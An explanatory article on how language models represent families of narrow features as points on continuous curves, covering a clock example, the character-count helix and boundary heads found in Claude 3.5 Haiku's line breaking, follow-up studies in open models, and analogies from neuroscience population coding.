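# Families of narrow features as discretized continuous manifolds

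## What does it mean for many narrow features to be points on one curve?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Training sets billions of numerical weights, and researchers have to work out afterwards what the weights compute. Inside language models, they have repeatedly found groups of narrow detectors that each cover part of a range. For example, one detector responds to Monday and another to Tuesday, or one responds near the start of a line of text and others further along. In several cases, the detectors sit in order along a smooth curve. Such a group may be many separate rules or a single variable that the detectors sample at intervals, and these possibilities lead to quite different explanations of the model.

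### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token, which it updates layer by layer. We can picture the list as an arrow, or vector, in a space with one dimension per entry, from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this list the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Every later layer takes its input from the stream, which does no computing of its own.

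The components that add to the stream are attention heads and the neurons of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, and each works in a small part of the space, often 64 or 128 dimensions. MLP neurons handle one token at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space, and every weight matrix with it, would not change the model's behaviour. The stream's individual entries therefore have no special significance, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

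A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, such as "this text is in French", and is usually pictured as one direction in activation space. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, traces this picture to the linear representation hypothesis, which assumes that features combine by adding their vectors and that the intensity of a feature is the length of its vector. Many successes support the hypothesis for some features, but in at least some models it does not hold for all of them.

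Models also seem to represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so some feature directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, a readout along its own direction gives 1 and readouts along the other two give −½ each. Setting negative readings to zero removes this interference, so the plane can represent three features without error when only one is active at a time. When all three are equally active, their vectors cancel, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one in which no feature is active. Superposition therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at a time.

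Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) exploit that sparsity to find the directions. An SAE is a small two-layer network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its first layer converts an activation $x$ into a long list of strengths, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its second layer rebuilds the activation as $zD$, a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary $D$. In the form that Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give, training minimizes

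$$\lVert x - zD\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

the reconstruction error plus a penalty $R$ that favours lists with few nonzero strengths. Researchers then read each dictionary direction as a candidate feature. The word "candidate" matters, because Shi and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs whose directions have barely moved from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

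Principal component analysis (PCA), an older and simpler method, finds the direction along which a cloud of activations spreads most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. It cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions, so it is poorly suited to decomposing a whole model. But it works well for a single quantity. If you average the activations at each value and run PCA on the averages, the leading components show what shape the values form.

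A shape on a plot doesn't prove that the model uses it, so researchers also intervene on the model's activations. In activation patching, they run the model on one input, replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from another input, and check whether the output changes to match. In steering, they push the activation in a chosen direction or along a chosen path. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) builds the push from a pair of prompts, such as by subtracting the activation for "hate" from the activation for "love". These tests can establish that an internal variable matters for a behaviour, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the result holds only for the distribution of inputs the researchers specified.

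### Twelve detectors on a clock face

In an invented example, a small model deals with whole hours, and an SAE finds twelve features in it, one per hour. The twelve feature directions all lie in one plane of the activation space and point to the twelve positions on a clock face. The direction for hour $h$ is $(\sin 30h°, \cos 30h°)$, so twelve o'clock points straight up, to (0, 1), and three o'clock points right, to (1, 0).

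Each feature acts as a detector that measures how far the activation points along the feature's direction, subtracts 0.8, and sets negative results to zero. A detector gives 0.20 at its own hour, 0.07 at the hour on either side, and zero at all other hours. The graph of these responses against the hour is the detector's tuning curve, a term from neuroscience. The twelve detectors form a feature family because they respond to different values of the same quantity. They also tile the circle, meaning that each covers a limited stretch, and the stretches overlap and leave no gap.

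The circle is a feature manifold, a smooth curve or surface in activation space whose points stand for the values of a quantity. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, since a single number (the angle) specifies a point on it. Its embedding dimension is 2, since a plane is needed to contain it. The gap between the two can be wider. For the count of characters in a line of text, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a one-dimensional curve in a six-dimensional subspace, as reported in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Nobody has verified that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition of "manifold", and Bhalla and colleagues concede that their own use of the term is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

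It is more sensible to treat the circle as one feature than to treat its horizontal and vertical coordinates as two. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a criterion for such cases. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if some choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. A hand that sweeps the whole dial meets neither condition. Its height fixes its horizontal position up to a choice of left or right, so the coordinates are not independent, and both are nonzero almost everywhere on the dial. Rotating the axes does not change this, since a circle looks the same from every angle.

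Suppose the model's task is to name the hour three hours after a given one. A solution could be described as a table of twelve rules: if the hour is one, answer four; if it is two, answer five; and so on. A heuristic ensemble is a set of narrow rules like these, each valid for some inputs, whose contributions combine to produce the answer. The subtitle of *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) calls this a "bag of heuristics".

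The other description is a 90-degree clockwise turn, which takes any point $(x, y)$ to $(y, -x)$. This is a parameterized rule, one operation stated in terms of a variable. In its general form it reads "for $k$ hours later, turn by $30k$ degrees", and here $k$ is 3. The two descriptions give the same answer for every hour:

| Hour | Position | Position after the turn | Hour found there | Table entry |
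|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.87) | (0.87, −0.50) | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.50, −0.87) | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | (0.87, −0.50) | (−0.50, −0.87) | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | (0.50, −0.87) | (−0.87, −0.50) | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | (−0.50, −0.87) | (−0.87, 0.50) | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | (−0.87, −0.50) | (−0.50, 0.87) | 11 | 11 |
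| 9 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | (−0.87, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.87) | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | (−0.50, 0.87) | (0.87, 0.50) | 2 | 2 |

The match is exact, because $\sin(30h° + 90°) = \cos 30h°$ and $\cos(30h° + 90°) = -\sin 30h°$.

The mechanisms can differ on inputs other than the twelve whole hours. A literal table has no entry for half past two, while the rotation sends it to half past five. A tiled ensemble of overlapping detectors matches the rotation at some of these inputs and only comes close at others, if each detector adds its answer's direction to the output in proportion to its response. At half past two, the detectors for two and three both give 0.17, so the sum points midway between five and six, as it does under the rotation. At a quarter past two, the detector for two responds more strongly than the detector for three, but the proportions are slightly off, and the sum points to about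 5:23 instead of 5:15. We therefore can't tell from correct answers on whole hours whether a model contains the ensemble or the continuous rule.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

When somebody reports that a family of features "is really" one curve, the report may contain up to four separate claims:

1. The features lie in order on a curve.
2. The points between them mean something.
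3. The model computes with the curve.
4. The curve gives a shorter account of what the model does.

Altering the clock example shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. If the twelve directions were evenly spaced around the circle but shuffled, with five next to eleven and eleven next to two, a lookup table would work as well as before, but no rotation would carry every hour to the one three hours later. Order along the curve is the easiest claim to check, because PCA on the twelve averages is usually enough.

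It takes an experiment to find out whether positions between the points mean anything. A model that has seen only whole hours may have twelve useful positions and nothing usable between them. If the model is adding three hours to a given time, researchers can steer the activation to the midpoint between two and three and check the output. It might be half past five. It might also switch from five to six at some threshold between the two points, or become nonsense. A smooth line on a plot isn't evidence that the positions between points have meaning, because the plotting software drew the line. The weekday circles found in real models have the same problem.

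A model can also contain a curve without using it. Engels and colleagues mention earlier work by Hanna and others, who found that numbers from 0 to 100 form a U-shape in a model's activations but that the shape had no causal role. Patching can test whether the model uses a curve, but the result may not show how. Swapping in the clock position for seven may well change the answer from five to ten, which would prove that later layers depend on the position, but not that they rotate it. They could instead use twelve separate detectors and a lookup table. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction in their six-step scale of claims about features. The fifth step requires that an intervention change behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth requires that the account predict the outcomes of changes it was not fitted to. For the clock, the sixth step would mean predicting the response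 at a quarter past two, or for "five hours later", before running the test.

How much shorter a rule is than a table depends on what each description must include. "Turn by 90 degrees" is shorter than twelve table entries, but a full description must also state which plane contains the circle, where twelve o'clock lies on it, and how to convert an angle back into a word. For one fixed interval, the rule is therefore only slightly shorter. For every interval from zero to eleven hours, the table grows to 144 entries while the rule stays one line long. If the model gets some hours wrong or treats noon as a special case, the rule needs exceptions and loses some of this advantage. A fair comparison must count all the information a reader needs to use each description, and the idea of description length addresses this problem.

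### Why a list of features is not enough

The dictionaries that researchers now extract are very large. Gurnee and colleagues used one with 10 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Sharkey and colleagues cite one with 16 million for GPT-4. Even the GPT-4 dictionary was lossy. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. But even if such a list were perfect, a reader who found the twelve hour-detectors scattered among millions of other entries would have twelve true facts about the model and no sign that the detectors belong together. Sharkey and colleagues object more generally that a dictionary treats a model as a "bag of features" and leaves the arrangement of the features unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues call the needless length of such a list a complexity tax.

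Splitting one curve into many features has practical effects too. Someone who tries to move the model's hour from two to three by turning up only the three o'clock feature adds a vector that pushes the activation off the circle, to a place where the model's later layers may never have received input. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as one reason steering through single SAE features is so often weak or brittle. They also warn that a researcher who inspects one such feature in isolation may miss its meaning or invent one.

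But replacing the list with a curve takes work. Gurnee and colleagues could study their curves directly because the variables were integer counts that they could compute for any text, and they still describe the approach as taking a lot of researcher time. When nobody has thought to name a quantity, researchers don't know what shape to look for, and the scattered detectors may be the only evidence that the quantity exists.

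## How does a language model know when a line is full?

Gurnee and colleagues found the character-count curve while studying how a model breaks lines of text. Source code, e-mail archives, court rulings and much of the other text that language models train on have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts such text must also predict its line breaks. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, published their study in October 2025. They examined the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public.

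A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, with no visible margin and no character counts attached. To place a line break correctly, it has to count the characters since the last newline, infer the width limit from earlier lines, subtract the count from the limit, and compare the remainder with the length of the next word. The study's main example is a prompt wrapped at 50 characters, whose unfinished last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", which would add nine characters including the space before it and bring the line to 51, so the correct continuation is a newline. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it would bring the line to only 46.

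To take measurements over many texts, the team stripped the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. At every width, Haiku was predicting newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

The researchers first tried to find the mechanism by probing and patching alone, and made little progress. They did not yet know that Haiku represents the current count and the line width separately, or that it stores the width only on newline tokens. They got the outline of the mechanism from an attribution graph, which traces one prediction back through the features that raised or lowered it. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, features for the position in the current line and for the width of the previous line activate features for the distance from the limit. Together with features for the planned next word, these activate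 features that favour a newline.

### Ten detectors on a curve

The features came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers together. To find the features that track position, Gurnee and colleagues averaged every feature's activation at each character count. Ten features had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. Each responds over a limited range of counts, and two are active at the same time for most counts. At the end of the aluminum prompt, where the count is 42, the active pair covered about 35–55 and 45–65 characters. These ranges are approximate, since 42 falls just outside the second. Features that respond at higher counts cover wider ranges. The team compares the family to place cells, brain cells that each respond in one part of an animal's surroundings.

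Other features besides these ten also depend on position. Between roughly 20 and 45 characters, one feature responds at every line width, another mainly in wide text, and a third mainly when the end of the line is close.

The researchers computed the curve separately, without using the features. They averaged Haiku's activations after layer 2 at each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. The averages form something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the other three. The team then rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, and the rebuilt averages followed the original curve closely, with slight kinks near the feature directions, like a smooth line approximated by short segments.

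The model therefore uses the positions between the ten detectors. A count that falls between the peaks of two features has its own place on the curve, specified by the relative strengths of the two or three active features. This is better evidence than a clock with only twelve hours can give, because real text supplies about fifteen counts for every detector. The evidence is still limited to whole numbers, since a line can't contain a fraction of a character.

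A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to read a quantity off a network's activations. A linear probe, which takes a single weighted sum of the activations after layer 1, predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, accounting for 98.5% of the variation in the count. This does not show that Haiku stores the count as distance along a straight line. The probe finds one direction in which the count rises steadily and gives no information about how the activations move in the others. Height alone likewise tells you how many steps of a spiral staircase you have climbed, but not that the staircase curves.

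Single activations are also noisier than the averages suggest. The team trained 150 probes, one per character count, to classify each token. After layer 1, the typical error was five characters. The probes' responses showed ringing, a side effect of fitting so many distinguishable values into six dimensions.

### Many rough estimates, one count

Haiku builds the count mainly with attention heads, whose outputs affect it four times as much as those of the MLP layers. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token it can read, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. The count is built from information about each token's length, which is already in the token's starting vector.

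The important heads in the first layer attend to the last newline by default. For about the first four tokens of a line, one of them attends only to the newline, raising the estimates for counts of 5 to 20 characters and lowering those for 30 to 80, since a line with so few tokens is probably short. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. When no attention goes to the newline, the head defaults to about 40 characters, roughly the length of eight average tokens. It lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to have fewer than four characters and raises it if they have five or more. When its attention is divided between the newline and other tokens, it blends the estimates in proportion.

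Other heads follow the same scheme with different cut-off points. Each first-layer head writes along almost a single direction, and the curve appears only when their outputs are added together. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97, because the second layer's heads also take the first layer's estimate as input and refine it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that producing the curve requires several heads, because for a given attention pattern a single head can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so it cannot add much curvature by itself.

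This stage looks more like a heuristic ensemble than a counter. Each head estimates the character count from the number of tokens and their typical length, rather than adding up the characters exactly, and different heads are informative over different stretches of the line. Together, these narrow rules produce a single variable. So we may have to ask whether a model uses many rules or one at each stage of a computation, rather than for the behaviour as a whole.

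### How the count meets the line width

A separate family of features on newline tokens responds to the length of the line that has just ended. Haiku thus has one curve for the current count and another for the line width. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compute the difference between the two.

The team trained a probe for every count and every width and compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the residual stream, the direction for each count is most similar to the direction for the equal width, but the similarity never exceeds about 0.25. After a boundary head's query matrix transforms the count directions and its key matrix transforms the width directions, the highest similarity is almost 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends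 strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

A single circle is enough to show why this works at every width. Suppose that count $i$ lies at the angle $\omega i$ and width $k$ at the angle $\omega k$, and that the head turns the count forward by a further $\omega\varepsilon$. The similarity between the two is then

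$$\cos\big(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\big).$$

The head's attention score depends only on $k - i$, the number of characters remaining, and is highest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain. If Haiku stored the line width $k$ and the character count $i$ as lengths along a single direction, the head could only multiply them, and no threshold on the product would detect full lines of every width. A full 50-character line would give 50 × 50 = 2,500, but an 80-character line would pass 2,500 at its 32nd character, with 48 still to go.

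Gurnee and colleagues found that a linear map can slide Haiku's curve along itself, even though the curve bends through six dimensions and most curves that bend so sharply have no such map. This makes the boundary head a good example of a parameterized rule, since one pair of matrices handles every combination of count and width that a table would have to list separately.

One boundary head is not precise enough, because its output rises and then falls as the end of the line approaches. The first boundary head in the study, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Haiku has several boundary heads with different offsets, usually about three in a layer. In the layer the team examined most closely, the first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and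 15. Each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but their sum is a two-dimensional curve on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. After finding one boundary head, the researchers predicted from the geometry that there had to be others, and found them.

About a third of the way through the model, these heads activate features that respond to the approaching margin regardless of the next word. The model compares the remaining space with the next word later. The team averaged the activations about 90% of the way through for every combination of characters remaining and next-token length, and found that the two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions. If $i$ characters remain and the next token has $j$, the token fits when $i - j \geq 0$. Because the directions are separate, a plane divides the combinations that fit from those that do not, and the model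 can compute which side a combination falls on with one weighted sum.

On real text, the plane had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it correctly ranks a random pair of positions, one where the line should break and one where it should not, 91% of the time. Some of the remaining error comes from the simple three-dimensional classifier and some from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word. Narrow features also appear at this stage. The most influential feature in the aluminum graph responds when the next word would overrun the line, and its two strongest inputs are a feature for the word "aluminum" and one of the boundary features. Other features respond when the next word only just fits, and they make a newline less likely.

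### Tampering with the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues first removed it by setting the main components of the count representation to zero in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token should have been a newline. As a baseline, they removed a random subspace of the same size.

They then changed the count without removing it. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average activation for the true count of 42 and added the average for another count $c$:

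$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{original}} - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

The researchers substituted the count in three adjacent early layers and on the last two tokens, keeping the counts on the two tokens consistent. The model's tendency to break the line changed with the substituted count, even when they altered only the six dimensions that contain the curve. Similar substitutions worked in the two-dimensional space for characters remaining.

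As in the clock example, substitutions alone cannot distinguish a rotation from a lookup table. The evidence for rotation is that the query and key matrices align the two curves at an offset, and that the heads' attention on ordinary text peaks at the distances implied by those matrices.

The team also used the mechanism to predict a failure. They found that some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, attend to the string "@@" in git diffs. Git diffs list changes to code, and "@@" marks a place where it might make sense to restart a line count. Adding "@@" to the aluminum prompt without changing the length of its lines drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break.

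Nearly any insertion might do some harm, so the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a newline moderately from its original 0.79 but left it as the top prediction. A few lowered it much more, and most of those looked like code or delimiters. The strings that most diverted the counting heads' attention also tended to change the prediction most. The disruption also occurred when the model was asked directly which of two lines was shorter. These results are good evidence that the researchers had identified where the count starts, though not about the shape of the curve.

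Gurnee and colleagues list many of the gaps in this account. They do not know how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width. It could use the longest line or a weighted average of recent ones. They did not study documents whose width changes, how the model allows for uncertainty in its own count, or special cases such as links and footnotes in markup. They also have no full account of how it handles words that span several tokens, or cases where several next words of different lengths are plausible. Haiku does not appear to simply move the probability of every word that is too long onto the newline, because its predictions at the end of a line were quite different from those for the same text without newlines. The researchers relied on discrete features throughout when studying how the model chooses the word itself.

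### The same curve in open models

Outsiders cannot inspect Haiku's weights, so the result needed checking on models that anyone can download. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), an informal web report, tests models from the GPT-2 (OpenAI), Pythia (EleutherAI), Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google) and Qwen (Alibaba) families on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives how often each model predicted a newline where one belonged, how well a linear probe could read the count at the best layer, and how much of the variance among the average activations the first three components captured.

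| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe R² | Best layer | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (all sizes) | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |

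The main finding holds in most of these models, where the averages form a smooth, ordered curve. SAEs for Llama and Gemma-2 contain hill-shaped position features, and the peaks of the twenty most position-sensitive ones cover almost the whole line. The directions of the selected features also reproduce most of the curve. Size alone does not explain which models learn the task, since the largest GPT-2 does far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects the training data matter more.

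The probes also work best in layer 3 or later, while Haiku's count was already clear after layer 1. Three components are mostly enough, where Haiku needed six. The smaller number of components may be partly due to the data, because the Anthropic team mixed many line widths and T-Tech used one.

The probe results are also purely correlational. In the table, probes recover the count slightly better from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, yet the smaller model gets far fewer newlines right. A model can evidently represent the count well and still fail to break lines in the right places.

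*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, a research preprint by Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), provides causal evidence from an open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The character count was clearest at layer 5, where a probe reached an R² of 0.86 and three components held 96.8% of the variance. Two of these components rotate as the count grows, while the third rises almost steadily. Removing all three increased the average error in placing a break at width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

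They then fitted an ideal helix to the model's activations and trained a small add-on to its weights to pull the activations towards the helix, which the Anthropic team had not tried. This training never rewarded a correct line break, but the average error over widths up to 300 characters still fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the task reduced it to 4.6.

The comparison runs weaken this apparent support for the helix. When Todd and colleagues trained the model only to represent the right number along a single direction, without a helix, the error fell to 7.9. Most of the gain therefore came from representing the number more cleanly, and the helical shape added little. They also copied the three helix coordinates from the improved model into the original one. This should have transferred the benefit if the helix contained it, but the error fell only to 12.9, so most of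 the improvement was outside the three dimensions they had targeted.

The helix may be less regular than it looks. T-Tech fitted a repeating period to the rotation and got about 155 characters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2, close to the 150-character width of the test text. Todd and colleagues got the same figure for Llama from counts up to 150. If this were a true period, the curve would go round again at higher counts, but they found that it does not. An ideal helix accounts for 69% of the variance in the relevant coordinates for counts from 20 to 150, but for only 18% when the range extends to 300. So "about one turn over the range tested" is a safer description than "a helix with a period of 155".

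None of this work tested for boundary heads. The closest evidence comes from a preprint on a different task, *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026). They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a set length that end in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Patching showed that the model stores the target length on the token after the number and reads it from there for the last time at layer 18, through three heads. One head responds most strongly early in the sentence, another from the middle, and the third just before the end, so they overlap much as Haiku's boundary heads do.

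The same heads also work when the prompt never states a length. If a prompt contains two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will be about as long. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings, and the model then predicted that the third would end correspondingly early. The heads' keys, which contain the target length, and their queries, which contain the current position, lie on two similar curves. For two of the three heads, the curves match best where the position equals the target length. For the third head, the best match is slightly offset. Ringing also appears here. In a large sample of text, the heads' output was also strong near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, SHA-256 hashes and the cells of text tables.

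This suggests that transformers of different origins learn the same way to measure remaining distance. However, two of the three researchers had worked on the Haiku study, so the evidence is not fully independent. The patching experiments also changed the stored length but not the curves' alignment, so the match between the curves is only an observation about their geometry.

### How the curve forms during training

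All of these studies examine fully trained models, in which a curve could be a by-product of some other way of solving the task. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) instead follows a small transformer as it learns to predict line breaks in synthetic text of one fixed width. The model improved abruptly, and an ordered one-dimensional curve for the character count emerged just as it began to predict line breaks accurately.

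Chaudhari removed the count's subspace at different points in training. Early on, this had no effect. As the curve took shape, removing the subspace increasingly damaged the model's predictions and suppressed its line breaks. The weights also changed in ways typical of an escape from a saddle point, a place where the error is nearly flat in most directions but slopes downwards in a few. Training can stall there for a long time. During the escape, the attention weights changed along only a few directions, and the error surface briefly curved downwards along one of them. Starting from smaller initial weights delayed the transition.

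The curve is unlikely to be a by-product in this model, because the curve and the model's reliance on it grew together. But the model saw only one line width, so it never had to infer a limit from earlier lines or align two curves to find the distance between them. The experiment therefore covers how the count forms, but how boundary heads develop during training is still unknown.

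## What did neuroscience learn from cells that each cover part of a range?

Haiku's character-count features have been compared to place cells, one of several kinds of brain cell that each respond over one stretch of a quantity. Neuroscientists have recorded from such cells for more than sixty years, and they too had to ask whether the cells are separate detectors or samples of a single variable. They have a convincing answer for a few families of cells. For others, whose responses look just as orderly, the evidence is weaker or points to the opposite answer.

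Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that fire most when a bar or edge lies at a certain angle, and less the further the angle is from that one. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described place cells in the rat hippocampus. The obvious way to describe either kind of cell is by the value at which it fires most, such as "vertical edge" or "north-east corner", which makes the brain look like a list of detectors.

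### Adding up broad responses

Such labels work badly in the motor cortex, which helps to control movement. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained rhesus monkeys to press a central button and then reach for whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. The eight targets sampled directions in three-dimensional space at roughly equal angles. Of the 282 arm-related cells that the researchers studied, 224 followed a simple rule:

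$$d(M) = b + k\cos\theta.$$

Here $d(M)$ is the cell's firing rate during the movement $M$, $b$ is a baseline, $k$ is the depth of the tuning, and $\theta$ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, for which it fires most. In one example, $b$ and $k$ were both about 17 impulses per second, so the fitted rate ran from about 35 in the preferred direction to almost zero in the opposite one. The researchers found no cells that responded to only one or two neighbouring directions, even though monkeys can aim their arms precisely.

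To recover the direction, the researchers let each cell contribute a vector along its preferred direction $C_i$, with a length equal to the change in its firing from baseline, and added the vectors up:

$$P(M) = \sum_i \big(d_i(M) - b_i\big)\,C_i.$$

The result is the population vector. A cell that fires below its baseline contributes a vector pointing away from its preferred direction.

In an invented example, eight cells have preferred directions spaced 45 degrees apart in a plane. Each cell has a baseline of 20 impulses per second and a $k$ of 10. The arm moves at 30 degrees, measured anticlockwise from straight right.

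| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change from baseline | Contribution (right, up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | +8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 45° | 29.7 | +9.7 | (6.8, 6.8) |
| 90° | 25.0 | +5.0 | (0, 5.0) |
| 135° | 17.4 | −2.6 | (1.8, −1.8) |
| 180° | 11.3 | −8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 225° | 10.3 | −9.7 | (6.8, 6.8) |
| 270° | 15.0 | −5.0 | (0, 5.0) |
| 315° | 22.6 | +2.6 | (1.8, −1.8) |

The contributions sum to (34.6, 20.0), which points at exactly 30 degrees, although no cell has that preferred direction.

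Recording only the 45-degree cell would give a much worse estimate. Its rate of 29.7 fits movements at 30 and 60 degrees equally well. Because the tuning curve is nearly flat around its peak, one impulse fewer would change the estimate to 15 or 75 degrees. The same missing impulse would shift the population vector by only 0.4 degrees.

Real cells are much noisier than that, since their firing varies even when a monkey repeats the same movement. If the noise is independent from cell to cell, with a standard deviation of 5 impulses per second, the typical error of the population vector is about 14 degrees with eight cells and under 3 degrees with 224. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of cells. Noise that many cells share would not average out this way.

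In the monkeys, the true direction of movement generally fell inside a 95% confidence cone around the population vector. *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988) then described the same code with 475 cells. These results show that the cells jointly contain the direction of movement, but not that the rest of the brain extracts it by adding vectors, just as a successful probe does not show what a language model uses.

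Researchers can also track the population vector over time. *Mental rotation of the neuronal population vector* (1989) describes a monkey that learned to move its arm in a direction 90 degrees anticlockwise from a light. Before the arm moved, the population vector turned gradually from the direction of the light to that of the movement. It turned at an average of 732 degrees per second, so the quarter turn took about an eighth of a second. The brain seems to have rotated a variable through all the directions in between.

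But cosine tuning allows a different explanation. Suppose the activity for the light's direction fades while the activity for the movement's direction grows. Halfway through, each is at half strength, and

$$\tfrac12\cos\theta + \tfrac12\cos(\theta - 90°) \approx 0.71\cos(\theta - 45°).$$

Every cell then changes its firing exactly as it would for a weaker 45-degree movement. The population vector passes through the intermediate directions even though nothing has rotated, and the only sign of the mixture is that the vector is about 29% shorter. The clock detectors have the same ambiguity at half past two, because two half-active detectors can look the same as one intermediate time.

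### What sets the width of a tuning curve?

Motor cells have very broad tuning curves, while many place cells have narrow ones. To compare such codes, theorists use Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of noisy responses determines a value. If the cells fire independently and the variance of each cell's impulse count equals its mean, then one second of firing gives

$$J(x) = \sum_i \frac{f_i'(x)^2}{f_i(x)},$$

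where $f_i(x)$ is the firing rate of cell $i$ at the value $x$ and $f_i'(x)$ is the slope of its tuning curve there. No unbiased estimate of $x$ can have a variance below $1/J$.

A cell's contribution to the sum depends most on the slope of its tuning curve. In the eight-cell example, the 45-degree cell fires more than any other during the 30-degree movement but contributes only 0.2, while the 135-degree cell fires below its baseline and contributes 5.4. A cell labeled by the peak of its tuning curve is therefore almost useless for detecting small changes near the labeled value.

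Since narrow curves have steeper slopes, we might expect them always to be better. Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, showed that the answer depends on how many variables the cells represent. Their rule holds for any shape of tuning curve and any distribution of impulses, and even allows for some shared noise. The reasoning is fairly simple if the peak rates and the density of cells stay fixed. Halving the width doubles the slopes, so each responding cell provides four times as much information. But fewer cells now respond to any given value. For one variable the number halves, so the total information doubles. For two variables it falls to a quarter and the total stays the same. For three it falls to an eighth and the total halves. In general, for width $\sigma$ and $D$ variables,

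$$J \propto \sigma^{D-2}.$$

So narrow curves help with a single variable such as heading, and broad ones help when cells represent three or more variables at once.

Even for one variable, narrowing the curves helps only up to a point, because once they stop overlapping, some values produce no response at all. Avoiding gaps also takes many more cells in several dimensions. If it takes 100 cells to tile one variable at a certain resolution, it takes about 10,000 for two variables and a million for three. Fisher information also accounts only for small errors, not for confusions between distant values, such as 30 and 60 degrees, which produce the same response in the 45-degree cell.

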